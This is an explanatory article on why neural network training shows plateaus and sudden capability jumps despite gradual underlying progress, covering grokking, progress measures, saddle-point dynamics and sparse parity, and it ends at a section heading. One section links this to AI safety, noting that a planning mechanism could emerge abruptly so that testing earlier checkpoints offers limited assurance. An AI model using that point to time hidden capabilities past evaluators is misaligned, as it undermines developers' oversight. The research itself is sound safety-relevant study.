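# Hidden gradual progress beneath sudden capability jumps in neural network training

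## What a sudden jump in training is, and what could be gradual about it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which training sets through many small corrections. On most tasks the network's performance improves fairly smoothly during training, but on some the score stays near the level of guessing for thousands of steps and then climbs to near perfection in a comparatively short stretch. The flat stretch is called a plateau, and the rapid improvement after it is a jump (some papers call it a phase change or phase transition). Since 2022 several research groups have looked inside small networks during the plateau, and in a number of cases they found a mechanism that had been growing steadily before the score rose. "Gradual" can stand for at least five different claims, and how much this finding implies depends on which one is meant.

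### How training changes a network

Training starts from random weights. At each step the procedure takes a batch of examples, compares the network's outputs with the right answers and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write the rule in a form that comes to

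$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $L$ is the average loss over the batch, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The factor $(1-\lambda)$ is weight decay: every step shrinks all the weights by a small fraction, which favours solutions that work with small weights. For this plain form of gradient descent, weight decay has exactly the same effect as adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2\eta}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss. So the optimiser is really pushing down the loss plus the penalty, and that sum is the training objective. (AdamW, a common variant, rescales each weight's step separately, and for it the equivalence is no longer exact.)

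A network can reach a low loss on its training examples without finding the rule behind them, so researchers hold some examples back and compute a separate test loss on those. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with addition modulo 5, where only the remainder after division by 5 counts. Suppose the training set contains 1+2=3, 1+4=0 and 3+4=2. A network could store these three answers (a memorising solution) or compute the sum (a generalising solution). Both solutions have zero training loss, but only the generalising one can be relied on to give 1 for 2+4, which is not in the training set.

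Weights also keep moving after the network gets every training example right. Zhao describes how weight decay can carry them slowly through the large region where the training loss is close to zero. The loss itself can also keep changing them. Classification networks mostly use cross-entropy, which depends on how much probability the network puts on the right answer, so it can keep falling after every answer is correct. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) notes that a network can classify every training example correctly and still have any cross-entropy below that of a uniform guess, which is about 4.6 with 97 possible answers. A level loss curve therefore gives the average loss over the examples but very little information about the weights that produce it.

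Researchers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and examine them afterwards to find out what the weights were doing. They hope to find a circuit, a set of weights that together carry out an identifiable computation. Under Zhao's definition, the proposed parts count as a circuit only if they are enough to reproduce the behaviour when the researcher interferes with the network in a specified way. The most common interference is ablation, which means deleting a component and measuring how much worse the loss gets.

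### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known jump in their paper *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to fill in the blanks of operation tables, where each entry is the result of combining two symbols. The network sees each symbol as a single unit, with no digits or other internal structure, so it can learn about a symbol only from the entries in which it occurs. This is a bit like solving a Sudoku.

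In their most striking run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. The network had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. It answered nearly all the training entries correctly in under 1,000 steps. It got almost none of the other half right until step 100,000, and needed close to 1,000,000 steps to learn those entries. The loss on this test half rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000 before it fell. Power and colleagues named this pattern grokking.

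Some of the suddenness comes from how people plot the curve. Plots of grokking often use a logarithmic time axis, which shrinks the stretch from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000 from nine tenths of the width to a sixth. The delay is more robust than the suddenness. Zhao measures it as the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy on unseen examples divided by the number needed on training examples. This ratio is roughly a thousand here, though it depends on the accuracy chosen.

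The amount of training data strongly affects the delay. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the entries available for training, cutting the data by 1 per cent raised the median time to success by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, the training and test curves ran close together. Weight decay also helped, more than halving the number of examples the network needed compared with most other changes that Power and colleagues tried. The network could still succeed without it, as it did in the division run, which used no weight decay in order to show how late success can come. A long plateau does not guarantee a jump, however, because on some tables the network never generalised. For $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, it only memorised the training examples, even with 95 per cent of the table to learn from.

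### Jumps when nothing can be memorised

Grokking needs a fixed training set that the network can memorise, but jumps also happen without one. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to take a list of 16 numbers, copy the first, and then output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Every step used 256 newly drawn lists. There are about $10^{19}$ possible lists, so lists almost never repeat, and training loss and test loss are practically the same. The loss still plateaued and then dropped abruptly. During the plateau, the network copied the first number correctly but failed on the sums, and tended to output the same symbol repeatedly.

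In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on ten textbook problems, such as binary addition and shortest path, using each training example at most once. On six of the ten, they saw a clear jump as they raised the training compute, and they saw similar jumps within single runs. They distinguish these jumps from grokking because performance on training and test examples starts out equally poor in their runs, so the jumps don't reflect a move from memorising to generalising.

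During a grokking plateau, the training loss is already low, but the test loss, which the optimiser never uses, stays high. When every training example is new, the flat curve is the loss that training is minimising, and the puzzle is why it falls so slowly. The same task can produce either kind of plateau. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that groks modular addition and found that, with enough data, the training and test losses fell sharply together. Barak and colleagues worked mainly with fresh examples, but saw grokking when they limited the number of examples.

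Language models fit neither description neatly. Their pre-training, the long first phase on general text, has no clean division between examples of a task that the model has seen and examples it has not. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) had to create a substitute division based on what the model had already encountered in its training text. In models of 35 to 130 million weights, accuracy rose on the "training" side before the other side for the five grammatical phenomena studied. This resembles grokking, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, concludes that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative results on grokking carry over to large-scale pre-training.

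### Progress measures

If something is developing gradually in a network while its usual score stays flat, another quantity should reflect it. Such a quantity is called a progress measure, and the term has two original definitions that don't quite match.

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as a single number that depends on the state of training (in practice, on the weights) and is "predictive of the time to successful convergence". One of their measures for parity, a task in which the answer depends on a few hidden inputs among many, was the furthest that any weight had moved from its starting value. Nanda and colleagues instead look for "metrics that precede and are causally linked to the phase transition" and that vary more smoothly than the transition does. Their best-known example is restricted loss, the loss the network would have if one kept only the components of its output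 that the finished circuit uses.

A quantity can meet one definition without meeting the other. The parity definition requires the quantity to predict when the network will succeed. The modular-addition definition requires an order of events and a causal connection, but it does not require predicting when the jump will happen. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to make that prediction.

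Gopalani and Hu tested whether hidden progress causes the jump by altering a transformer's attention during training. Attention sets how strongly each position in a sequence draws on each other position. Their progress measure is the share of attention that falls on the positions the task requires, calculated from the absolute values of the attention scores because scores in this network can be negative. The share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and it was already climbing between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly moved. Multiplying the attention at the correct positions by ten made the network converge sooner, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made it converge much later. This is decent evidence that the timing of the jump depended on the growing attention pattern, rather than the two merely occurring together.

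According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually work out the completed mechanism at the end of training, derive such a measure from it, and then apply the measure to earlier saved checkpoints. This works well for reconstructing the history of a jump, but it is of little use to someone in the middle of a run who does not know what the network is about to learn.

### Five things "gradual" can mean

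The weakest claim is that the weights move in small steps, which the update rule guarantees. This rules out very little, because it would also be true of a network that drifted at random until it found a solution. Barak and colleagues call that possibility stumbling "in the dark" and argue against it in the case of parity.

Next is the claim that the training objective falls along the way. This is nearly guaranteed too. Write $J$ for the objective and $g$ for its gradient; a small enough step then gives

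$$J(\theta-\eta g)\approx J(\theta)-\eta\lVert g\rVert^2,$$

which is lower than $J(\theta)$ unless the gradient is zero. Real training departs from this when a batch is unrepresentative or a step is too long. The guarantee covers only the objective as a whole. It does not extend to the test loss, which in the division run rose for something like 100,000 steps, and it does not tell anyone which part of the network produced the fall.

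*Early growth* is the claim that a mechanism is measurably forming before behaviour changes. No update rule guarantees this, so one has to look inside the network to check. One example is the attention pattern that Gopalani and Hu tracked through the plateau.

*Stepwise payoff* is the stronger claim that each part of the mechanism lowers the training objective when it appears. The natural test is to remove a part at the checkpoint where it first appears and see whether the objective gets worse at that checkpoint. Early growth can occur without evidence of stepwise payoff. Naidu and colleagues could read intermediate results, such as the carry in binary addition, from inside their networks while the loss was still nearly flat. They call these features "quiet" because they had not yet brought a noticeable gain. Even a gain too small to notice would count as a payoff, so this observation doesn't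 rule out stepwise payoff or confirm it.

*Advance warning* is the claim that a measurement available during training can predict a jump and its timing. In a discouraging example, *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapted three measures from earlier work to the simple task of judging whether two numbers have the same parity (both even or both odd). Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs (passes through the training data) before the test loss did. Weight movement levelled off early, and the remaining measure changed at about the same time as the test loss. Barez and colleagues describe nearly all the evidence that internal changes lead to behavioural changes as retrospective.

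### Why the distinction matters for planners

AI safety researchers disagree about whether ordinary training could assemble a planner, a mechanism inside the network that represents possible actions, predicts their results, and chooses an action by comparing those results. They disagree partly about how training could build one, because a planner has several parts, and predicting results seems to be of little use until another part uses the predictions to choose.

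Training is much more likely to find a mechanism if each part is useful on its own. Suppose a mechanism has ten parts, each with a one in a hundred chance of appearing in any given attempt. If the parts are useless until all ten are present, the chance of success is one in $10^{20}$ per attempt. If each part is useful as soon as it appears, so that training keeps it, collecting all ten one after another takes about a thousand attempts. Gradient descent doesn't pick parts at random like this, but the same contrast applies. A mechanism that can only arise by a lucky leap should be rare, while one that a series of small improvements leads to should be expected wherever the task rewards it.

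Stepwise payoff bears most directly on that argument. Small steps and a falling objective would occur even in a run that never produced a planner. Early growth helps somewhat because it shows that a mechanism need not appear all at once, but its parts might have formed for another reason or by luck. Advance warning matters for whether developers could notice such a mechanism in time. Barez and colleagues point out that if a capability can appear after a little more training, testing the behaviour of earlier checkpoints gives only limited assurance about the finished model.

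## Why steady descent can show a flat curve and then a drop

A loss that falls at every moment of training can look flat for a long time and then drop. This happens when a network's output depends on several parts multiplied together, because each part grows at a rate that depends on the strength of the others. Even a network with only two weights behaves this way, and it is small enough to solve exactly.

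### The downhill identity

As the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the separate steps of training merge into a smooth path, which researchers call gradient flow. Each weight moves at a rate equal to minus its own gradient, so $d\theta/dt=-\nabla L$. The chain rule then turns the earlier estimate for one small step into an exact rate:

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=\nabla L\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2=-\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

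The loss $L$ falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, so it never rises and stops falling only where the gradient is zero. With weight decay, $L$ is the whole training objective.

The sum on the right divides the fall in loss among the weights. At any moment, each weight's movement either lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, given the current values of the other weights. But a part of a mechanism may not lower the loss on its own, because its gradient may depend entirely on the other parts being present. The identity also allows the loss to fall arbitrarily slowly. Where the gradient has length 0.01, the loss falls by only 0.0001 per unit of time, too slowly to see on an ordinary plot.

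Real training takes steps of finite size, which can overshoot the minimum. For the loss $\frac{1}{2}Sx^2$, where the curvature $S$ measures how quickly the slope changes, one step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta S$. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and $S$ is 210, that factor is −1.1, so $x$ changes sign and moves 10 per cent further from the minimum at every step. With any fixed learning rate, $x$ moves further away at every step whenever $S$ exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 200 in this example.

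*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary networks spend much of their training at this limit. In one run, an image-recognition network with a learning rate of 0.01 reached a curvature of 200 at around step 2,900. Its weights then began to oscillate, and the loss rose. The run recovered because the oscillation moved the weights towards a region of lower curvature. The loss kept rising and falling over short stretches but fell overall.

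Averaging out the oscillations gives a smoother path, called the central flow, along which the loss falls steadily. Cohen and colleagues derived it informally for training that uses all the data at every step. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) later derived it as a formal limit of gradient descent in one regime. The central flow differs from gradient flow, so exact results about gradient flow need checking against real runs.

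Random batches add noise, so a single step can raise the average loss. With AdamW, the squared-gradient formula no longer gives the rate of descent, and momentum from earlier gradients can make the loss rise for a while.

### Two weights that need each other

Suppose a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its output is $ab$. The target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, $L=\frac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$. Gradient flow gives

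$$\frac{da}{dt}=b\,(1-ab),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=a\,(1-ab).$$

Each weight's growth is proportional to the other weight. If both start at 0.01 they stay equal, and their product $u=ab$ obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(1-u),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{u}{1-u}=\frac{u_0}{1-u_0}\,e^{2t}.$$

While $u$ is small, the factor $1-u$ is close to 1, so the product multiplies by about 7.4 in every unit of time.

| Time | Each weight | Product | Loss |
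|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.4999 |
| 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.490 |
| 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 6.9 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.00005 |

Only 2 per cent of the total fall in the loss happens in the first third of this run, and 73 per cent happens in the second third. Yet the product grows by a factor of 100 in the first third and 50 in the second. The loss depends on how far the product is from 1, and that distance barely changes as the product grows from 0.0001 to 0.01. The loss falls at a rate of $2u(1-u)^2$, which climbs from 0.0002 at the start to about 0.3 when the product reaches one third. The rate increases roughly 1,500 times while the rule that updates the weights stays the same. On a plot of the logarithm of the product, the plateau would be a straight rising line.

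This model has early growth, because the product grows measurably long before the loss visibly falls. Whether it has stepwise payoff is less clear. At time 2.3, deleting either $a$ or $b$ (setting it to zero) raises the loss from 0.49 to 0.50. The deletion test therefore credits each weight with 0.01, but the two together have lowered the loss by only 0.01, so the gain can't be divided between them. At time 0 the same test gives 0.0001. Each weight does help lower the loss from the start, but by an amount that would be lost in the noise of a real run, and only because the other weight starts at a small nonzero value.

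The plateau also depends on both weights starting small. If $a$ starts at 1 and $b$ at 0, then $b$ grows at full speed immediately, and the product reaches half the target in about 0.6 time units with no plateau. A mechanism that can reuse a part that training has already built for another purpose may therefore form much faster than one whose parts all start from almost nothing. This matters for planners, since some of their parts could have other uses.

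### More parts

Now let the output be a product of $k$ weights, all of which must be present. The growth of each one is

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=\Big(1-\prod_j w_j\Big)\prod_{j\neq i}w_j,$$

that is, the remaining error times the product of all the *other* weights. With every weight at 0.1, this comes to about 0.1 for two weights, 0.01 for three and 0.001 for four. The time needed to reach half the target rises accordingly:

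| Number of weights | Each starts at 0.1 | Each starts at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 99 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 |

The number of weights also affects the shape of the curve. With two weights, the percentage growth rate is constant at first, but with three or more it rises as the weights grow, so the plateau is flatter and the final drop is sharper relative to the plateau's length.

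In every run in this table, the weights grow continuously and the loss falls throughout. But the slowest run takes about a thousand times as long as the two-weight run from the same starting value, and a developer with a fixed budget would probably stop it long before the loss dropped sharply.

A gradual path may also lead away from the mechanism. If we add a penalty of 0.01 times the square of each weight to the four-weight model and again start at 0.1, the loss initially pushes each weight up at a rate of 0.001, while the penalty pulls it down at a rate of 0.002. All four weights shrink to zero. The training objective falls steadily from 0.5003 to 0.5, although the completed mechanism would have brought it down to about 0.04. With two weights, the same penalty does little harm because the initial upward push is 0.1, much larger than the penalty's pull. Descent by small steps therefore doesn't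 guarantee that training finds a mechanism whose parts need each other, even if the complete mechanism would greatly lower the objective. Whether training finds it depends on how many parts must grow together, how strong they are at the start, and how heavily they are penalized.

### Exact results for linear networks

The two-weight model is part of a larger theory. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) studied deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. A single matrix can compute anything such a network can, but it would learn without an initial plateau because the speed at which its weights change doesn't depend on the weights in other layers. The plateaus of a deep linear network therefore come from its layered structure, not from the difficulty of the task.

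Under certain assumptions, a network with two layers of weights separates into independent copies of the two-weight model. There is one copy for each pattern of association between inputs and outputs, and its target is the strength $s$ of that association. If one measures time in suitable units, the product grows from $u_0$ to $u_f$ in

$$t=\frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{u_f\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u_f)}.$$

An association twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. When a task contains several associations of very different strengths, the network learns them one after another, and the loss can fall in a series of steps.

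The assumptions are fairly demanding. The inputs must be uncorrelated and equally variable, the learning rate small, and the starting weights arranged so that different associations do not interfere. Saxe and colleagues tested how much the assumption about starting weights matters by training networks from small random weights on an artificial data set of 32 items arranged in a tree, and the measured curves stayed close to the formula. A network with a nonlinear function (tanh) between its layers behaved similarly on this task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

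### Stays near saddle points

In the two-weight model, the point where both weights are zero is a saddle point, meaning that the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Moving from there to $a=b=0.1$ lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.49, while moving to $a=0.1$, $b=-0.1$ raises it to 0.51. The gradient is tiny near a saddle point, so training moves through the area slowly. A network with small initial weights starts close to a saddle point.

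Larger networks have many more saddle points. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) explain where they come from in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. A hidden neuron applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on. Suppose we train a network with one hidden neuron until it fits the data as well as one neuron can, then add a second neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Changing the new incoming weights has no effect on the network's output, because the outgoing weights are zero. Changing the outgoing weights has no effect either, if a neuron with zero incoming weights outputs zero. The larger network therefore has zero gradient at a solution it could improve on, and under mild conditions that solution is a saddle point. Training can move from the best one-neuron solution to the best two-neuron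 solution and so on, with a plateau near each. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning.

This requires the parts to grow one at a time, and Zhang and colleagues find two causes of such staggered growth. In linear networks, as in the formula above, the cause is that associations in the data differ in strength. In networks where a unit's growth depends on the square of its size, small differences in the starting weights are enough. In the simplest case, $dv/dt=v^2$, a unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99, when a unit that started at 0.009 is still at about 0.08. We can tell the two causes apart by adding units, which should shorten the plateaus only in the second case, because the largest starting values then lie closer together. As predicted, more attention heads (separate units of attention) sped up a simplified transformer in simulations, while extra width did almost nothing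 for a linear network.

*Alternating Gradient Flows*, by Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), describes how a two-layer network changes during each plateau in the loss. Most neurons are still too small to affect the output, and the paper calls these dormant. A dormant neuron first turns, adjusting the relative sizes of its weights so that its output lines up with the remaining error. Its direction changes much faster than its overall size, by a factor of roughly a hundred for a neuron of size 0.01. When one neuron grows large enough to affect the output, the loss drops and the active neurons readjust together. The error left over then determines which way the remaining dormant neurons turn.

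This procedure closely predicted the order, timing and size of the drops in several simplified networks, including one that learned modular addition. That network trained on the entire addition table, so the result doesn't by itself explain a grokking plateau. Kunin and colleagues' proof that the procedure matches gradient flow covers only diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input by the product of two weights and add up the results, and it holds only as the starting weights shrink to zero. They acknowledge that real loss curves often show no visible steps. Many small drops might add up to a smooth curve, but their experiments don't test that.

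Small starting weights are important in nearly all of this work. Zhang and colleagues found that larger random starting weights gradually shortened the plateaus, and large enough ones generally remove saddle-to-saddle learning. Strictly, the weights only have to start near a configuration in which the network acts like a smaller one. A linear network with large weights of this kind skipped the first plateau but still had later ones. The path out of each saddle must also stay close to such configurations. Tanh networks probably fail this second condition in general, so they may leave the first saddle as expected and then behave differently. The analysis of how the weights move covers only two-layer networks, though simulations of deeper ones often showed the same pattern.

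Two results from 2026 extend the theory to deep nonlinear networks, but only for the first departure from a saddle. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) study networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. They prove that along the best route away from the origin, one pattern of weights dominates more in deeper layers, and by the sixteenth layer it is at least twice as strong as any other. They suggest that these networks go on to visit a series of saddles, but have not proved it.

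Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long the first plateau lasts when the activation function is smooth. Suppose the first $r$ layers start with weights of size $\varepsilon$ and the rest start at ordinary size. The plateau's length doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$ if $r$ is 1, grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ if $r$ is 2, and grows like $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ if $r$ is 3 or more. The exponent depends on the number of small layers, not the network's total depth. The table of products above shows the same pattern, where starting ten times smaller added 2.3 time units for two weights but multiplied the time by about 10 for three and by 100 for four.

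Rawal and DeWeese tested the formula on two standard image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. They used a single run to fix one constant for each number of small layers, and the formula then closely predicted the waiting times in the other runs. The predictions also held with ordinary finite steps and random batches. This makes it much less likely that the long wait is an artefact of linear networks or of infinitely small steps.

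Their theory, however, assumes a network with a single output number and inputs that have some direct correlation with the answer, because the small weights first amplify that correlation. Parity has no such correlation, since no single input gives any information about the answer. Even so, Barak and colleagues prove that under gradient flow, an idealised parity network has an error of at least 49 per cent for nearly all of the time before it succeeds, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

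## How gradients find a combination of inputs: parity and staircase functions

Barak and colleagues found that networks learn parity tasks gradually, even though an incomplete set of the right inputs gives no information about the answer. Parity is a hard test for the idea that jumps have gradual causes, because a network seems to have nothing to improve on until it has found the whole combination. Staircase functions are closely related to parity, but each newly found input lowers the loss, so comparing the two shows how much these intermediate improvements help learning.

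### The sparse parity task

Each example is a list of $n$ numbers, every one of them 1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of $k$ of these numbers, at positions the learner does not know:

$$y=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$$

The task is called sparse when the hidden set $S$ is small compared with $n$.

Suppose the label is $x_1x_2x_3$ and a learner guesses $x_1x_2x_4$. Multiplying the guess by the label gives $x_1^2x_2^2x_3x_4=x_3x_4$, which is 1 as often as it is −1. So a guess with two of the three inputs right agrees with the label exactly half the time, as does a guess with none right. The same cancellation happens for any two different sets of inputs, so a learner that scores guesses by how often they match the label can't tell which wrong guesses are close.

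With $n=50$ and $k=3$ there are 19,600 possible sets. Each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 20 examples are usually enough to identify the right set. If the labels contain no errors, ordinary algebra can find it quickly. But gradient descent mostly works with averages over examples. Any method that learns only from noisy averages (a statistical query algorithm) needs on the order of $n^k$ queries to find a hidden set of size $k$, which is hardly better than trying every set.

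A natural first guess is therefore that networks find the right combination by random search. The loss gives no visible guidance, and each batch of examples would shift the weights slightly until they happened to land on the right combination. This would produce a long flat loss curve with a sudden drop.

### The case against random search

Barak and colleagues first tested how reliably networks learn parity. They tried 15 configurations: six ordinary two-layer networks, eight single neurons with unusual activation functions such as a sine wave, and a network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums together. They combined these with $n$ of 10, 20 or 30, $k$ of 2, 3 or 4, three loss functions, three kinds of random starting weights, and batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the four learning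 rates. Transformers and networks with the minimum number of neurons also learned parity, but less reliably.

The time to success grew roughly as a power of $n$, with an exponent that rose with $k$. A search through all possible weights, or through all subsets of the inputs, would take time exponential in $n$. With $n=30$ there are about a billion subsets, but only 27,405 of size 4. Nothing in the networks or their starting weights favoured small sets, yet training was faster when the hidden set was smaller. This alone doesn't rule out random search, because a search somehow restricted to sets of the right size would also take about $n^k$ attempts.

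The distribution of success times is harder to explain by luck. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the first success is more likely to come on the first attempt than on any other. With 19,600 equally likely sets, about 50 in a million random searches would find the right set on the first attempt. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none finished much faster than usual, though some were far slower.

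They also trained several runs from the same starting weights on different random examples. The loss curves were similar, while runs from different starting weights varied widely. A search driven by the randomness of the examples should show the opposite pattern. At larger $n$, the power law also broke down and the exponent got worse, which would not happen if the search simply drew sets at random.

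A separate experiment on network width also counts against random search. If neurons were searching independently, a network with a thousand times as many should finish about a thousand times sooner. Barak and colleagues tested networks of up to three million neurons with $k=3$, and the time to success levelled off. Extra width mostly got rid of the very slow runs. None of this evidence requires looking inside the network.

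### How the gradient reveals the hidden inputs

The alternative is that the gradient already distinguishes the right inputs from the wrong ones before training has made any visible progress. A single neuron is enough to see this. Let its output be $\hat y=\max(0,\,w\cdot x)$, a ReLU applied to a weighted sum of the inputs, and let the loss be $-y\hat y$, which is lower when the output is large on examples labelled 1 and small on those labelled −1. (Barak and colleagues call this the correlation loss.) One such neuron can't compute parity, but its gradient is still informative:

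$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot x>0)\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all examples, and $\mathbf{1}(w\cdot x>0)$ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise.

If $n=5$, the label is $y=x_1x_2$ and all five weights start at 1, the neuron is active at the start exactly when most of the inputs are positive. Its activity therefore equals $\frac12(1+\mathrm{Maj}(x))$, where $\mathrm{Maj}(x)$ is 1 if most inputs are positive and −1 if most are negative.

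For the relevant weight $w_1$, the product $y\,x_1$ simplifies to $x_2$ because $x_1^2 = 1$. The gradient therefore depends on how strongly the majority correlates with $x_2$. This correlation is 3/8, because $x_2$ determines the majority only when the other four inputs are tied, which happens in 6 of 16 cases.

For an irrelevant weight such as $w_3$, the product $y\,x_3$ is $x_1x_2x_3$, so the gradient depends on how the majority correlates with this product. Counting the cases gives −1/8.

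| Weight | What $y\,x_i$ becomes | Correlation with the majority | Gradient | Weight after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant ($w_1$, $w_2$) | The other relevant input | 3/8 | −3/16 | 1.1875 |
| Irrelevant ($w_3$, $w_4$, $w_5$) | A product of three inputs | −1/8 | 1/16 | 0.9375 |

After one step, the two largest weights are those on the hidden inputs.

The same calculation works for larger sets. Multiplying the label by a relevant input removes that input from the product and leaves $k-1$ factors, while multiplying it by an irrelevant input leaves $k+1$. The correlation between a function and a product of inputs is called a Fourier coefficient. A function has a *Fourier gap* of $\gamma$ at the set $S$ if its coefficient on every set made by removing one member of $S$ is larger in size, by at least $\gamma$, than its coefficient on every set made by adding one. If the neuron's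 activity has such a gap at the set of relevant inputs, those $k$ inputs can be identified from a sufficiently accurate estimate of the gradient because they have the $k$ largest entries. For the majority function, the coefficients on products of $k-1$ inputs are $(n-k)/(k-1)$ times as large as those on products of $k+1$ inputs, a ratio of 3 in the example above.

The signal weakens quickly as $k$ grows. With $n=51$ inputs, the gradient on a relevant weight is about 0.056 when $k=2$ and about 0.0011 when $k=4$. Each example contributes −1, 0 or 1 to the gradient estimate, so after $t$ examples the accumulated noise is around $0.7\sqrt t$ and the signal is $t$ times the gradient. The two are equal after about 160 examples for $k=2$ and 380,000 for $k=4$. In general, the gradient shrinks like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so the number of examples needed grows like $n^{k-1}$.

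This explains most of what the experiments found. The signal grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows only in proportion to the square root of time, so the right weights gradually separate from the rest and no run can finish much earlier than the others. The growth rate also depends on $k$ and on the starting weights. Barak and colleagues suspect that the exponents worsen at large $n$ because the weights drift during training, which changes the gradient being estimated, but they have not established this.

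The calculation also shows why the hidden inputs are not useful individually. If $w_2$ started at zero, the neuron's activity would not depend on $x_2$, and the gradient on $w_1$ would vanish. As in the product model, each relevant weight gets a gradient only if the other is already nonzero, which random starting weights ensure.

### Why the error stays flat while the weights grow

Parity networks with many neurons are too complicated to analyse exactly, so Barak and colleagues proved their result about the plateau for an idealised network. This network splits the inputs into $k$ equal blocks, each containing exactly one hidden input, takes a weighted sum of each block, and multiplies the sums. The gradient is zero on average for the weights on all the other inputs. The weights on the hidden inputs grow as in the product model, but without the factor for the remaining error, so they never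 level off.

With $k=3$ and relevant weights that start at 1, gradient flow gives $v(t)=1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at time 1. Suppose each block has 10,000 inputs and the irrelevant weights are all 1 or −1. Their contributions partly cancel but typically still add up to about 100 in size, so a relevant weight of 2 or 5 rarely affects the sign of its block's sum. The error drops below 49 per cent only when the relevant weights reach about 35, at time 0.97.

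The general theorem applies when $k$ is at least 3 and the product of the relevant weights starts out positive. The share of time spent above 49 per cent error is then at least $1-O\big((n/k)^{1-k/2}\big)$, which approaches 100 per cent as the inputs get longer. With blocks of 100 inputs and $k=3$, the same calculation gives about 71 per cent, so "nearly all" holds only for longer inputs or larger $k$.

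Barak and colleagues saw the same thing in ordinary networks when they plotted individual weights. The loss visibly improved only after the relevant weights had overtaken all the irrelevant ones. Their progress measure, the largest weight movement, rose during the plateau. It rose differently when the network trained on meaningless labels, as one would expect if it picks up the accumulating signal and not just noise. They did not work out a formula for its path. Wide networks with polynomial activations improved steadily from the beginning, so learning parity does not always involve a plateau.

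Their theorem about ordinary two-layer networks is much less general than the experiments. It requires an even $k$, starting weights of exactly 1 or −1 in matched pairs, and batches of about $n^k$ examples. With batches that large, a single step is enough to identify the hidden inputs. Training then continues only in the second layer, with the first frozen. The theorem therefore shows that the information is in the gradient at the start, but it doesn't cover the slow accumulation that small batches produce. Another of their theorems covers batches of any size, but only for the idealised network with known blocks.

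*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) narrowed this gap by proving that a two-layer network can learn parity from about $n^{k-1}$ examples if each update uses only the sign of the gradient. This number of examples matches the lower bound for methods based on noisy averages. The number of neurons required depends on $k$ but not on $n$.

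Parity also shows that a downhill path can exist but barely help gradient methods. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*. These networks combine inputs in a tree where every node multiplies and adds the results from the branches below. They proved that, for any target the network can represent, any imperfect setting of the weights is connected to one with lower loss by a continuous path along which the loss never rises. The networks can represent parity of all $n$ inputs, but gradient methods cannot learn the class of parities in a number of steps polynomial in $n$.

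Furman and colleagues propose very flat saddle points as the explanation. At a partly trained point they analysed, moving a small distance $r$ can lower the loss by at most a constant times $r^{\,n/2+1}$. With $n = 32$ inputs and $r = 0.1$, that is $10^{-17}$ times the constant. They did not show that training stalls at this point.

### Functions that pay for one input at a time

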